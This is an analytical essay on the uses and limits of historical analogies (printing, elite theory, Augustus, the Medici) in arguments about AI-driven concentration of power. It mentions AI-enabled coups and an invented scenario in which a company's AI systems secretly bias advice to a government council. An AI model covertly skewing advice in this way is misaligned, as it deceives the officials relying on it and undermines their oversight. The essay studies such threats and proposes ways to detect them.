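# Historical analogies in reasoning about AI risk and their limits

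## What a historical analogy claims, and why people use them about AI

A historical analogy is an argument that what held in a past case (the source case) will hold in a present or future one (the target) because the two are alike in the ways that matter. Suppose a bank failed after lending heavily against property, and someone predicts that a second bank with the same sort of loans will fail too. The first bank is the source case, the second is the target, and the prediction rests on the similarity of their loans. If the second bank holds far more capital, that is a disanalogy, a difference between the source case and the target that may undermine the inference.

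People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue by historical analogy. When they discuss how governments should handle AI, a common comparison is to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) traced this comparison through 43 scholarly works. When they discuss who will end up controlling AI, the comparisons are more varied: coups by a handful of soldiers, wartime projects that officials kept secret from legislatures, companies that ruled countries, and elites who supposedly hide how much they control.

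People use historical analogies about AI risk because they lack direct evidence. Nobody has yet used a highly capable AI system to take over a state, so there are no cases to count or examine. Archaeologists often have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. Potters in Peru today make similar marks to identify their own pots in a shared kiln, and this comparison may be the only way to learn what the old marks meant.

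*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, makes a similar case to lawmakers. It argues that good policy need not wait for observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. It adds that no two technological changes are fully parallel. But the bomb is a favorable example for its argument, because physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a theory of political power that is nearly as good.

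### What makes the inference work

An argument by analogy starts from two cases, a source and a target, that are alike in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so we infer that the target has that feature too, or one like it. Every analogy fits this form, including bad ones, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for telling which ones are valid.

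A likeness can be real and still have no bearing on an analogy's conclusion, so we can't judge an analogy by adding up the likenesses and subtracting the differences. The philosopher Achinstein gives an example. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too.

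Hesse, a philosopher of science, described the missing requirement as causal. The shared features must help cause the further feature in the source case, and the target must not be known to lack an essential part of that cause. If the first bank failed because its manager stole the deposits, even an exact match between the two loan books gives no reason to expect the second to fail. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of things, so cases that don't look alike, such as a wooden press and a computer program, can still be worth comparing.

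### The worry about concentrated power

In these arguments, power means the ability to get things done and to make decisions that other people have to live with. Power is concentrated when only a few people make the decisions that matter for everyone else. The actors discussed most often are frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models), heads of state, and security agencies (the military and intelligence bodies that would run such systems for a government).

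"Hidden power" covers two ideas that need different evidence. Latent power is power an actor holds but does not use in ordinary times. It can be public, like an emergency power written into statute. A concealment claim says that powerful people deliberately hide how much power they have, and it requires evidence of intent. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates both in an invented scenario. Executives of a fictional company could seize the council that governs American AI but don't need to, which is latent power. Their systems also tilt the council's advice in ways that weaker models cannot detect, which is concealment if the executives arranged it.

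Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, begins with the fact that large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads such an enterprise has to persuade those people that it is good, or at least tolerable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes this need for cooperation as a limit on how extreme a project can get. If AI systems can do the work, that limit disappears, first for whoever has the best systems. People whose labour nobody needs also lose the option of withholding it. Hadshar expects the danger to come from several routes that reinforce each other: outright seizures of power, fortunes large enough to bypass institutions, and interference with the public's ability to see what is going on. The seizures of power include the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately takes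 over a state using AI in place of human supporters. Hadshar wrote a report on such coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden.

Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Competition between AI companies may remain strong, so that ordinary customers keep getting better models and no small group gets far ahead of everyone else. Capabilities may also spread quickly. More companies can afford to compete at the frontier if the main expense shifts from training a model to running it, and companies that are behind can catch up if AI that improves AI gives only a modest boost. Voters, the media, civil society and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from extreme concentration of power, and they will fight it if they can tell what is happening. Governments can tax and redistribute. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armed forces tend to buy new technology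 slowly. A would-be ruler who doubts that an AI system is loyal may also not dare to rely on it.

Competition and diffusion mainly affect whether one group can pull ahead of the rest. They do less to protect people whose work no group needs, since ten rival companies could all manage without them. Institutions matter most for those people, but Hadshar replies that today's checks and balances developed in a world that relies on human labour. That reply depends on a strong premise, that AI will take over nearly all valuable work. Hadshar concedes that if a few essential tasks still need people, the people who do them could gain bargaining power for a time. Hadshar also says the predicted outcome would be far more extreme than anything in the past, which makes it hard to support with historical evidence.

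### One case, five jobs: the printing press

Hadshar's profile says in a brief aside that technology has always automated bits of human labour, and that one such technology, the printing press, helped shift power from the church towards city merchants. Someone who uses that claim to predict how AI will affect the distribution of power could be using it in any of five ways: to illustrate a point, to prove that something is possible, to supply a base rate, to show a causal mechanism, or to provide a model for policy. Each use requires a different standard of proof.

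An analogy is only an illustration if the argument still stands without it, and an illustration only has to be clear and not badly wrong. Hadshar's argument would stand without the comparison to printing, because it rests on what happens when machines replace most labour. The comparison helps the reader picture a machine changing who has power.

An existence proof is a case used only to show that something can happen, not how often it does. One case is enough, but it has to be true, so its details matter. The part of the printing claim about the church is well supported. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Cities that attracted printers might have been rebellious anyway, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built the first press, to isolate the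 part of the difference that came from printing.

The claim about merchants is shakier. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) found that cities which got presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, and that ports gained the most. Commerce drove most city growth in that period, so merchants very probably got richer. But that doesn't mean they took over the church's power, and in Germany much of what the church lost went to territorial lords. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman 2017) found that these lords took the wealth of monasteries that closed during the Reformation. New building shifted from churches to palaces and administrative offices, and graduates of Protestant universities increasingly went into administration. The paper found no matching shift of resources towards private uses,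 though it allows that business may have gained in ways it did not measure.

So printing does prove that a new information technology can help to break a dominant institution's hold. The words "towards city merchants" are on much weaker ground. Someone who joined Rubin's result to the German record might well predict that the state collects the winnings, which is a rather different forecast for AI. (Joining them is itself a step: Rubin studied the press, while Cantoni and colleagues studied the Reformation.)

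A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to count together. Printing cannot supply a base rate for AI because it is a single technology. Although the figures from Rubin and Dittmar compare many cities, they measure how a press affected a city's prospects, not how often new technologies shift power.

Comparing printing with other technologies requires choosing which ones, and that choice determines much of the answer. Hadshar groups it with water mills, spinning jennies and factory machines. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) groups it with writing, industrialisation and the internet, and reassuringly concludes that all of them were disruptive but eventually became governable. Both views could be right, since a society can bring a technology under control after it has shifted power. Either list is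 also prone to selection bias, the error that arises because the cases we can see differ systematically from those we cannot. People don't think to list a machine that left the powerful where they were.

To make a definite forecast about AI from the history of printing, someone has to explain how the press shifted power and then check that the parts of that mechanism are present in AI. One possible mechanism is cheap copying. The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and a London School of Economics essay describes the result as competition in a market for ideas where the Catholic Church had held a religious monopoly. Another is commercial skill. Dittmar points to the hundreds of arithmetics and merchants' manuals printed between 1480 and 1550, which taught readers to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, so much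 of the benefit stayed in the cities that had presses.

On either of these accounts, the main question about AI is how widely it will spread. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* is optimistic, arguing that open-source AI is now proliferating as printing presses did when they reached every major European city within half a century. Hadshar's evidence suggests that AI may not spread as widely. By one estimate, Grok-4, a leading model, cost $480 million to train, and companies already use some models they have not released to the public.

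Cantoni and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which may be the most interesting one for AI. Before the Reformation, rulers needed the church to make their rule legitimate, and the church demanded land, tax exemptions and political influence in return. Protestant reformers offered legitimacy and asked for less in return. Once rulers had this alternative, they could take the monasteries. Hadshar has a similar worry about citizens' labour, that the powerful gain when they no longer need people they used to have to bargain with. On this reading, it matters less how many people own a press. But the two cases differ greatly, because printing displaced scribes while creating work for papermakers, translators and booksellers, whereas Hadshar is imagining a technology that replaces most kinds of worker at once.

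A historical analogy used as a model for policy has to meet the strictest requirements. The source case must be true, the policy must have caused the result, and the same conditions must hold now. Analogies to printing have a poor record of meeting these requirements. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports a speech by Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Al Olama argued that the Middle East fell behind because the Ottoman sultan banned printing in 1515, to protect calligraphers' jobs and prevent fake Qurans, and that the ban lasted 200 years. He concluded that governments should not overregulate AI.

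Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, drew much the same analogy with the printing press at a Paris trade fair in June 2026. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he compared the American block on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models to a ban on printing. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he defended open-source AI by saying that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire both tried to resist the press.

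The Ottoman ban may never have happened. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe, which Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century and twentieth-century historians made standard. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) reprints, Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban, and that Europeans came up with the idea while trying to explain why Ottomans did not print. Heavy regulation of AI may still be a mistake, but this case is not evidence that it is. Even if there had been a ban, Al Olama would still have the harder task of showing that it caused the decline.

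Printing in early modern England is a better documented source case and offers a different lesson. According to McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), the legal researcher Ali Ekber Cinar found that influence over the rules for printing required both money and a direct connection to the trade, and that a broad range of participants was essential to prevent monopoly and censorship. This is advice about who should take part when governments write the rules, and it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be.

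Bommasani and colleagues offer an example of more careful use. They draw on tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented data about harm, but they consider only moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and they work partly from documents of the time. They also say they do not assume that AI companies share those industries' motives.

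## Theories that say real power is hidden

Anyone who argues from history about who will control AI has to know who held power in the past, and many writers believe the visible record is wrong about this. Their claims differ greatly in strength. A government may have emergency powers that it rarely uses. A large employer may keep an awkward subject off the town council's agenda without speaking to a councillor. A secret group may run a country through people who only appear to be in charge.

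Evidence for the weaker of these claims, such as the text of an emergency law, is not evidence that a secret group exists. People can easily go from accepting one claim to accepting the next because each implies that power is more concentrated than it looks.

### Power that governments hold in reserve

In *Crises reveal centralisation*, Stefan Schubert (2023) argues that people underestimate how centralised power is because they rely on two bad rules of thumb. "Extrapolation from normalcy" is the assumption that the power an actor seems to have in fairly normal times is a good guide to its overall power. "Naive behaviourism" is the assumption that an actor's power corresponds directly to its official and easily observable actions. Together these rules make governments look weak, since companies carried out projects as consequential as the internet with a good deal of freedom, and most of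 the world's nearly 200 countries make many decisions without open foreign interference.

Schubert's evidence against these rules comes from crises. During the Second World War, many countries put much of their economy under central control. During the Covid pandemic, many governments drastically restricted what people and companies could do. Countries that want nuclear weapons have had less freedom than their formal independence suggests, and the United States and other powerful nations have substantially reduced, though not stopped, the spread of those weapons.

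Schubert argues that powerful governments usually leave people alone mostly because of ideology. Liberal governments believe that individuals should be free to pursue their own projects, and powerful countries broadly accept that other states should run their own affairs. He thinks people who discount ideology mistake this restraint for weakness and overlook that governments put security ahead of those ideals in an emergency. He also thinks observers underestimate governments because of "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to forget that other people think ahead, which leads them to expect governments to drift into disaster without acting.

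Schubert then applies this to AI, arguing that governments mostly leave AI companies alone while AI systems are weak. He predicts that the US government would step in if it came to see AI progress at an American company or in another country as a security threat. Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested this prediction.

Schubert's examples show that a government can take control quickly in a crisis, but not how often this happens, so they support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. They are all crises in which strong governments managed to act. A fair reference class would also have to include the crisis that destroyed the Russian state in 1917.

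It is also unclear whether crises reveal power or create it. A government at war hires officials, passes laws and raises taxes, and so gains powers it did not have before. Schubert himself says that powerful actors typically increase their effective power when they move to prevent a disaster. The difference matters a great deal for the claim that power is already centralised today, but it may not matter much for a forecast about AI, since the government ends up in control either way.

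His cases also mix the power to stop something with the power to direct it. Closing restaurants and blocking a weapons programme stop people from doing things, and only the war economies involved governments telling industry what to make. A state that could shut down a frontier AI developer might still be unable to run one if the researchers refused to work for the state.

Schubert adds that the US government may never intervene, because weaker actors know that it could and may try to look less threatening or keep in close touch with officials. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both an intervention and a lack of one would fit it. A researcher would need evidence that companies changed their plans for fear of intervention, such as an internal memo or testimony from someone involved, to tell a strong government that has no need to act from a weak one that cannot.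 Otherwise latent power is fairly easy to investigate, because the laws, budgets and police forces behind it are mostly visible, as are governments' failed attempts to use them.

### Influence without a visible conflict

If a company drops a plan because it expects officials to object, the government has changed the outcome without doing anything. Schubert takes this point from the political theorist Steven Lukes, whose book *Power: A Radical View* (1974) grew out of a long argument among American social scientists over who ran the country's cities.

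The sociologist Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta by asking knowledgeable people who was powerful there and then interviewing the people they named. He concluded that a small group dominated the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a reputation for power is not the same as power. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) called for a test that could disprove the claim that an elite rules. The researcher must specify exactly who belongs to the elite, then find a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite's wishes conflict with those of other groups. Under this test, the elite rules if it regularly gets its way on those decisions.

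Dahl then studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). As a rough measure of influence, he counted how often a person successfully introduced an important policy or vetoed someone else's. He concluded that different people had influence over different issues and that no single group ran the city.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz agreed with Dahl's criticisms of the sociologists but replied that this method settles the answer in advance. They argued that power has a second face, which people exercise when they help maintain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public debate. When they do this well, there is no decision for a researcher to study.

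One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples comes from Dahl's own research. Mayor Richard Lee of New Haven worked with a citizens' commission that never made a proposal of its own or vetoed one of his. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. Dahl himself had noted that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. The record fits both readings, which is a problem for Dahl but doesn't show that Bachrach and Baratz were right about the commission. Showing that would require finding proposals that Lee wanted but gave up.

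Dahl thought it improbable that a secret group ran New Haven, because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at one. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people can dominate a city without realising it if nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. Such people aren't hiding their power, so they would have no secret to reveal in an interview.

The *Introduction* to an issue of the *IDS Bulletin* on power, poverty and inequality summarises the three dimensions of power that Lukes distinguished. The first, which Dahl studied, is the power to win when people openly make decisions. The second is the power to decide which issues come up at all. The third is the ideological power to get people to consent to their own domination. According to Lukes, both Dahl and his critics had assumed that power appears only where there is conflict. In passages that *Lukes on power*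 (2010) quotes, he answers that the most effective way to use power is to prevent conflict from arising.

It is hard to tell whether people who say they are content have been manipulated. Dahl conceded that an elite might shape opinion so well that it produced a false consensus, but he insisted that a researcher would still need something like his test to confirm it. Lukes answers that a latent conflict exists when the interests of the powerful contradict the "real interests" of the people they exclude, even if those people are unaware of it. He thinks claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute.

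Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a study that Lukes used, shows what such evidence might look like. It compares two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, where several steel companies operated, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not act until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation had kept the issue from coming up for years, although the company had said and done very little. Two towns are a small sample, and Gary also had a stronger party organisation, which may explain part of the delay. The comparison is still a real test, because it could have shown that Gary acted no later than East Chicago.

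The facts in Crenson's book cannot settle whether the delay was against the interests of people in Gary. Someone who cares most about clean air will say that it was, and someone who cares most about jobs may disagree, even if they accept all of those facts. Lukes came to accept a similar view. In *Power and Luck*, he and a co-author argue that every conception of power depends on a particular moral and political viewpoint, including those that social scientists present as purely analytical.

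Later research also weakened Dahl's case in the cities where the argument began. The sociologist G. William Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, reports that the political scientist Clarence Stone went back to Atlanta, studied decisions as Dahl had demanded, and largely vindicated Hunter. Domhoff restudied New Haven, using new interviews, documents that Dahl had not been able to see, and Dahl's interview notes, which Dahl shared. When the papers of Mayor Lee and his chief aide became available around 2000, they showed that Yale University had played an even larger part in getting federal money for the city than Domhoff had thought. He concludes that landowners and developers who profit from growth dominate most American cities, including New Haven. Domhoff was a party to this dispute, so he is not a neutral judge of who won, but the archives did add evidence that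 the interviews had missed.

Domhoff complains more broadly that researchers can seldom reconstruct a decision without archives or whistleblowers, partly because politicians have good reasons to confuse people about who did what. He therefore prefers to combine four signs of power: who has most of what people value, who holds the key positions, who wins when decisions are made, and whom well-informed people consider powerful. Each sign can mislead. Dahl's followers pointed out that a group may be rich by accident and that people in high office may be figureheads. But when several signs agree, a flaw in any one of them is less likely to explain the result. The signs can also count against the claim that a group holds power, as in two studies that found business leaders less prominent in foreign cities than in American ones.

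Researchers could look for the unseen influence of AI companies in the same way. They could compare legislatures in places where one developer employs many voters with those in similar places where none does. They could also look for bills that someone drafted and then dropped. If a legislature has never discussed an issue, that is weak evidence of influence, because its members may not care about the issue.

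### What Mills wrote about secrecy

In June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies joined G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian, France. The political scientist Austin Sarat wrote about the lunch in *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World's New "Power Elite"* (The Fulcrum, 2026). The title refers to a book by the sociologist C. Wright Mills, which Sarat describes as an exposé of the "hidden forces" that controlled the US government.

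Mills (1956) argued in *The Power Elite* that the leaders of the large corporations, the military and the executive branch of government made the country's most important decisions. They held their posts openly. Many had similar backgrounds, belonged to the same clubs and moved from one hierarchy to another, so a general might join a company's board and a company's president might become Secretary of Defense. Their interests also coincided, especially once the Cold War had made military spending permanent. Mills wrote that there is "nothing hidden about" this elite, "although its activities are not publicized", and he denied that his theory required a "secret plot".

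Mills also thought that the elite was often divided and united only on certain points and in certain crises. Schubert holds a similar view of governments. *Another Side of C. Wright Mills* says that readers too often take *The Power Elite* to claim that a ruling class dominates American power. Mills had rejected the phrase "ruling class" because it assumes that the economically powerful must also rule politically.

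Mills did allow for some concealment. He wrote that official secrecy about national security let the elite mask its intentions, and he suspected that part of the elite remained hidden, though he admitted he had no proof. He also said that its members had "planned and plotted". But in his account, the plotting came only after changes in large institutions had put certain people in a position to cooperate, and some of them took advantage of it.

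Most of his theory can therefore be checked, since anyone can find out who held which post and where they had worked before. But Mills did not study a series of decisions to see whether the elite won, a large gap that Dahl noticed at the time. Similarly, the lunch in Evian shows that AI executives have remarkable access to heads of government, but not who gets their way when the two sides disagree. Nor is it evidence of hidden power, since it was on the official agenda and photographers were there. Sarat himself remarks that Mills would not have imagined such people acting so openly.

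Dahl's other objection applies to theorists who do believe in a hidden group. If a town's visible leaders do not look like a ruling elite, the theorist can say that covert leaders stand behind them. If the covert leaders turn out not to rule either, the theorist can propose another group behind them, and so on without end. A theory defended this way is almost impossible to disprove.

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a broader criticism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the idea that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted and planned it. He accepted that people conspire, but argued that conspirators seldom get what they planned and that many social events are side effects nobody intended. For example, a person who urgently wants to buy a house does not want house prices to rise, but their arrival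 in the market tends to raise them. So the people who gain from an event need not have caused it, which is a good reason to be cautious about treating wealth as a sign of power. But Popper's argument does not rule out any particular conspiracy.

Domhoff believes that power in America is highly concentrated, but he rejects conspiracy theories. In *There Are No Conspiracies*, he writes that when leaders make stupid mistakes, such as the CIA's failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, believers in a conspiracy say they failed on purpose. He also argues that secret groups and illegal plans in the United States always come to light. This second argument is weakened by selection bias, because he can only know about the secrets that did come to light.

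### Dark forests and hidden competence

Mills thought that most powerful people did not want to hide, so he did not need to explain why they would. Some people who write about AI on internet forums have tried to explain it, using an idea from the search for alien life. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* explains that we may see no aliens because they are all hiding, since any civilisation that gives itself away gets destroyed. The idea's name comes from the novelist Cixin Liu, who compared the universe to a dark forest in 2008.

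Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to ordinary life in *Dark Forest Theories*. Good shared houses exist, but their members keep them private to protect the trust between them, so a newcomer complains that nobody is setting any up. Public meetups can be poor because the people who would improve them go to private ones. Some people try to persuade AI companies to change, but they do it quietly because the companies tend to ignore anyone who calls them terrible. Raemon admits that the deadly threat in the original story is too extreme for some of these cases, and none of them involves a ruling elite.

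A commenter on Schubert's essay goes further, arguing that people who are centralising power may have strong reasons to hide it, act through proxies, or make power look decentralised. The commenter thinks technological change since the 1960s has made alliances less stable and hiding therefore more likely, but leaves open how much of politics works this way and how much consists of stable factions trading favours.

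The motive is realistic, and historians have documented rulers and companies that hid their control. But a motive to hide doesn't show that people succeeded in hiding. Elites also differ from aliens in an important way, because an alien civilisation can stay safe by keeping quiet, whereas people who run a country have to get others to do things. In the LessWrong discussion *dark forest theories*, one commenter argues that even an alien civilisation gives off detectable signs if it does anything at all. Another replies that we see no civilisations because only those that hide have survived.

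That reply works only if exposure is usually fatal, and in politics it usually isn't. Presidents, billionaires and the heads of AI companies are among the most visible people in the world, and being known to be powerful helps them attract allies and put off rivals. The argument also gives no way to tell what is hiding, since the lack of visible evidence fits secret tyrants and secret guardians equally well. A commenter on Raemon's post used the same reasoning to suggest that networks of rich people may be secretly fighting totalitarianism.

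The most detailed forum argument concerns intelligence agencies. In 2023 a LessWrong author suggested that a small, "hypercompetent" group might be hidden behind the incompetence that outsiders see in government. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* makes the argument more carefully. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

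According to this argument, outsiders think a whole agency is like its worst offices because most of the stories they hear come from people who left those offices. Corruption, bad management and dull work make people leave, while employees in the well-run parts tend to stay and keep quiet. On this view, the people at the very top may also be very unlike the officials below them, because they have survived threats from rival elites and constant attempts at infiltration by foreign agencies. Agencies can also keep large secrets, because they divide information among their staff and an employee who is offered money for secrets will probably assume that the agency is testing them.

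The first part of this is a sound warning about selection bias, and it supports the author's more modest conclusion that agencies are probably a mixture of capable and incapable parts. The author also says that posing as an incompetent bureaucrat is excellent camouflage. That claim weakens the theory, because it allows any blunder to count as a disguise.

Readers of the earlier version replied with evidence of incompetence. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were top priorities for the US military, and both went horribly wrong. One reader recalled that senior commanders in Afghanistan accepted inflated figures from their subordinates about how well they were training the Afghan army. The same reader pointed to military procurement, where the government often agrees to pay a supplier's costs plus a fee, and where the software company Palantir had to sue the Army. A weaker example was the F-35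 fighter, which the reader said did not suit America's recent wars. Somebody else answered that a weapon can be worth having because it deters wars.

In response, the author conceded that "hypercompetent" had been a poor choice of word, that the two wars were good evidence against hypercompetence, and that the state of procurement was very strong evidence against it. But the author also argued that a hidden group would use its few trusted people sparingly, to avoid infiltration, and so might leave procurement alone. The author named this assumption as a main reason why it is hard to say what observation would prove the theory wrong. In the theory's defence, the author argued that the evidence for incompetence at the top is also weak, because outsiders cannot see the top.

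That defence is right that if nobody can see how able senior intelligence officials are, nobody should be confident that they are fools. But a brilliant agency might still do what the elected government tells it to. Domhoff says that careful studies of the CIA's and the FBI's illegal operations found that top government officials had authorised all of them. Evidence that senior intelligence officials are skilled would therefore add little support to the claim that a hidden group rules.

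A commenter on *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important*, the LessWrong version of the same essay, offers a simpler explanation for the mixture of skill and failure. The commenter thinks that governments employ some of the most competent people in the world and some of the least, but that they lack coordination. The leaders of a large organisation can concentrate on only one or two goals at a time, and everything else carries on by itself. On this view, a government can carry out an impressive operation and lose a war in the same year without anyone hiding anything.

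### How much silence proves

The philosopher Brian Keeley thinks that being hard to falsify is not enough reason to dismiss a conspiracy theory. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), he points out that conspirators, unlike the particles physicists study, try to mislead investigators. Someone investigating a real conspiracy should therefore expect missing and misleading evidence. The forum essay *Paranoia* describes the same problem with used cars. A buyer who suspects the dealer is dishonest can hire an inspector, but the inspector might be dishonest too, and so might the agency that rates inspectors. The essay offers no clear solution.

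Keeley's own objection is that as contrary evidence piles up, believers have to suppose that more and more people are lying or deceived, until they trust so few sources that they have little basis for believing anything. The intelligence-agency theory has this problem with lie detectors. Its author calls it a mistake to assume that they don't work, and wrote under the earlier version that nobody should trust even honest experts who say they don't, since military disinformation may have reached them. A commenter on *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* replied that scientists are nowhere near building an accurate lie detector and that the paper the author cited does not support the claim. If the author is wrong, it is hard to see who could correct the mistake, because the author has already ruled out the experts.

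A calculation shows how little can follow from finding nothing. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a concealed elite runs a certain country. If the elite exists, it is good at hiding, and there is a 95% chance that an investigation will find no trace of it. If it does not exist, there is a 99% chance of finding no trace, with the last 1% covering false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they describe the kind of elite that the forum authors have in mind. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the elite exists after the investigation finds nothing:

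(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.986 ≈ 0.096

So finding no trace of a concealed elite lowers the probability that one runs the country from 10% to about 9.6%. Among 1,000 such countries, a concealed elite would run 100. Investigators would find nothing in 95 of those and in 891 of the other 900. Of the 986 countries with no trace, 95 would have a concealed elite, or about 9.6%.

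Silence is therefore almost no evidence either way. It slightly lowers the probability of the theory, but not enough to refute it. Silence would support the theory only if it were more likely when a concealed elite exists than when one doesn't.

How much a failed investigation lowers the probability of a hidden elite depends on how well the elite hides. If only 30% of concealed elites could escape an investigation, finding nothing would cut the probability from 10% to about 3%. A believer can avoid that drop by supposing that the elite is better at hiding, but then finding nothing is weak evidence either way, and the case for the elite needs other evidence. Nobody can settle how well large groups keep secrets by choosing a convenient number, because that is a question about history.

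Repeated searches help only a little. Ten investigations that found nothing would lower the original 10% to about 7% if they were independent. In practice they are not independent, because a group that can fool one journalist can probably fool the next in the same way.

Raemon's examples are stronger because they rest on more than a lack of public evidence. In a city full of people who enjoy meetups, there is good reason to expect a good one, and if it is not public, it is probably private. Believers in a concealed elite would need a similar reason to think that the visible elite is not the whole story. But Mills and Domhoff can point to people in visible positions who already seem to have a great deal of power, so there is no obvious gap for a hidden group to fill.

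Finding a trace would change the probability of a concealed elite much more than finding none. In the imaginary 1,000 countries, investigators find traces in five that have a concealed elite and in nine that do not, so a trace would raise the probability from 10% to about 36%. Most traces would still be false alarms, so the quality of the trace matters. An anonymous rumour is much weaker evidence than company records showing that a supposedly independent owner takes orders from someone else.

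Good evidence of hidden control and intent might be written instructions, payments to front men, or testimony from several insiders who had no chance to agree on a story. Believers should also say in advance what would count against their theory. If the theory is about intelligence agencies, for example, they could agree that it will lose support if the highest-level archives open after fifty years and show only ordinary muddle. Investigators may be able to test AI systems in a way they can't test human advisers. In Hadshar's invented scenario, a company's AI systems tilt the advice they give to a government council. Investigators could ask the systems the same question many times, changing only whether the company stood to gain from the answer. A consistent difference would show that the advice was biased, but investigators would still need evidence such as an email to show that the executives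 had arranged it.

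## Rulers, companies and conquerors as precedents

Several powerful people in the past tried to hide what they controlled, and their cases are evidence of how well this can be done. Augustus and Cosimo de' Medici are not standard examples in writing about AI, but they come first here because they are a good test of the concealment claim. Both took deliberate steps to look less powerful than they were, and people who lived under them wrote down what they thought was going on.

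### Rulers who kept the old offices

By 30 BC Octavian, Julius Caesar's adopted son, had won Rome's civil wars and commanded all its armies. In January 27 BC he told the Senate that he was giving his powers back. The senators named him Augustus and put him in charge, for ten years, of a group of provinces that held most of the legions. From 23 BC he also had a tribune's powers without being a tribune, so he could propose laws and veto other people's. Rome still elected consuls, and the Senate still met. In the *Res Gestae*, his account of his career, meant for publication after his death, Augustus wrote that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office and exceeded them only in influence.

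Cassius Dio, a senator who wrote a history of Rome in the early third century, says Augustus claimed to be taking the dangerous provinces to spare the Senate trouble, when his real aim was to leave the senators without soldiers. Tacitus, writing about a century after Augustus died, describes him gradually taking over the work of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws. But both historians knew the outcome, so their accounts are weak evidence of what people thought at the time.

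People who lived under Augustus are better witnesses. The geographer Strabo wrote that Rome had entrusted Augustus with its leadership and made him master of war and peace for life. The poet Ovid, whom Augustus had banished, wrote that Caesar was the state. Dio reports that during a food shortage in 22 BC, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. He refused, but the demand suggests that the crowd didn't think he had retired.

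Modern historians disagree about how much of this was pretence. Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), treated the restored Republic as a façade for the rule of Augustus and his faction. Fergus Millar argued in a 1973 article, *Triumvirate and Principate*, that even this overstates the secrecy, since writers of the time referred openly to one-man rule. On either view, Augustus spared the senators from having to acknowledge a king, after some of their predecessors had murdered Julius Caesar for seeming too much like one.

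The Roman case supports one worry about AI, that institutions can keep operating long after they have stopped deciding anything. A legislature could go on voting while the real decisions moved to whoever controlled the AI systems the government relied on. But Rome gives little reason to expect that people would notice. Augustus's power rested on soldiers, and anyone could work out who commanded them. If a company biased the advice its AI systems gave to officials, as in Hadshar's invented scenario, there might be no equally obvious sign of who held power.

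Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, dominated Florence from 1434 until he died in 1464. In those thirty years he held the city's highest office for only three terms of two months each. Florence filled its chief offices by drawing names from bags every two months, to stop any faction from holding on to the government. Officials called *accoppiatori* chose the names. The draws continued after Cosimo came back from exile in 1434, but the *accoppiatori* put in so few names that they could more or less choose the winners. His supporters kept extending this as a temporary measure. Nicolai Rubinstein worked out the details from the city's records in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966).

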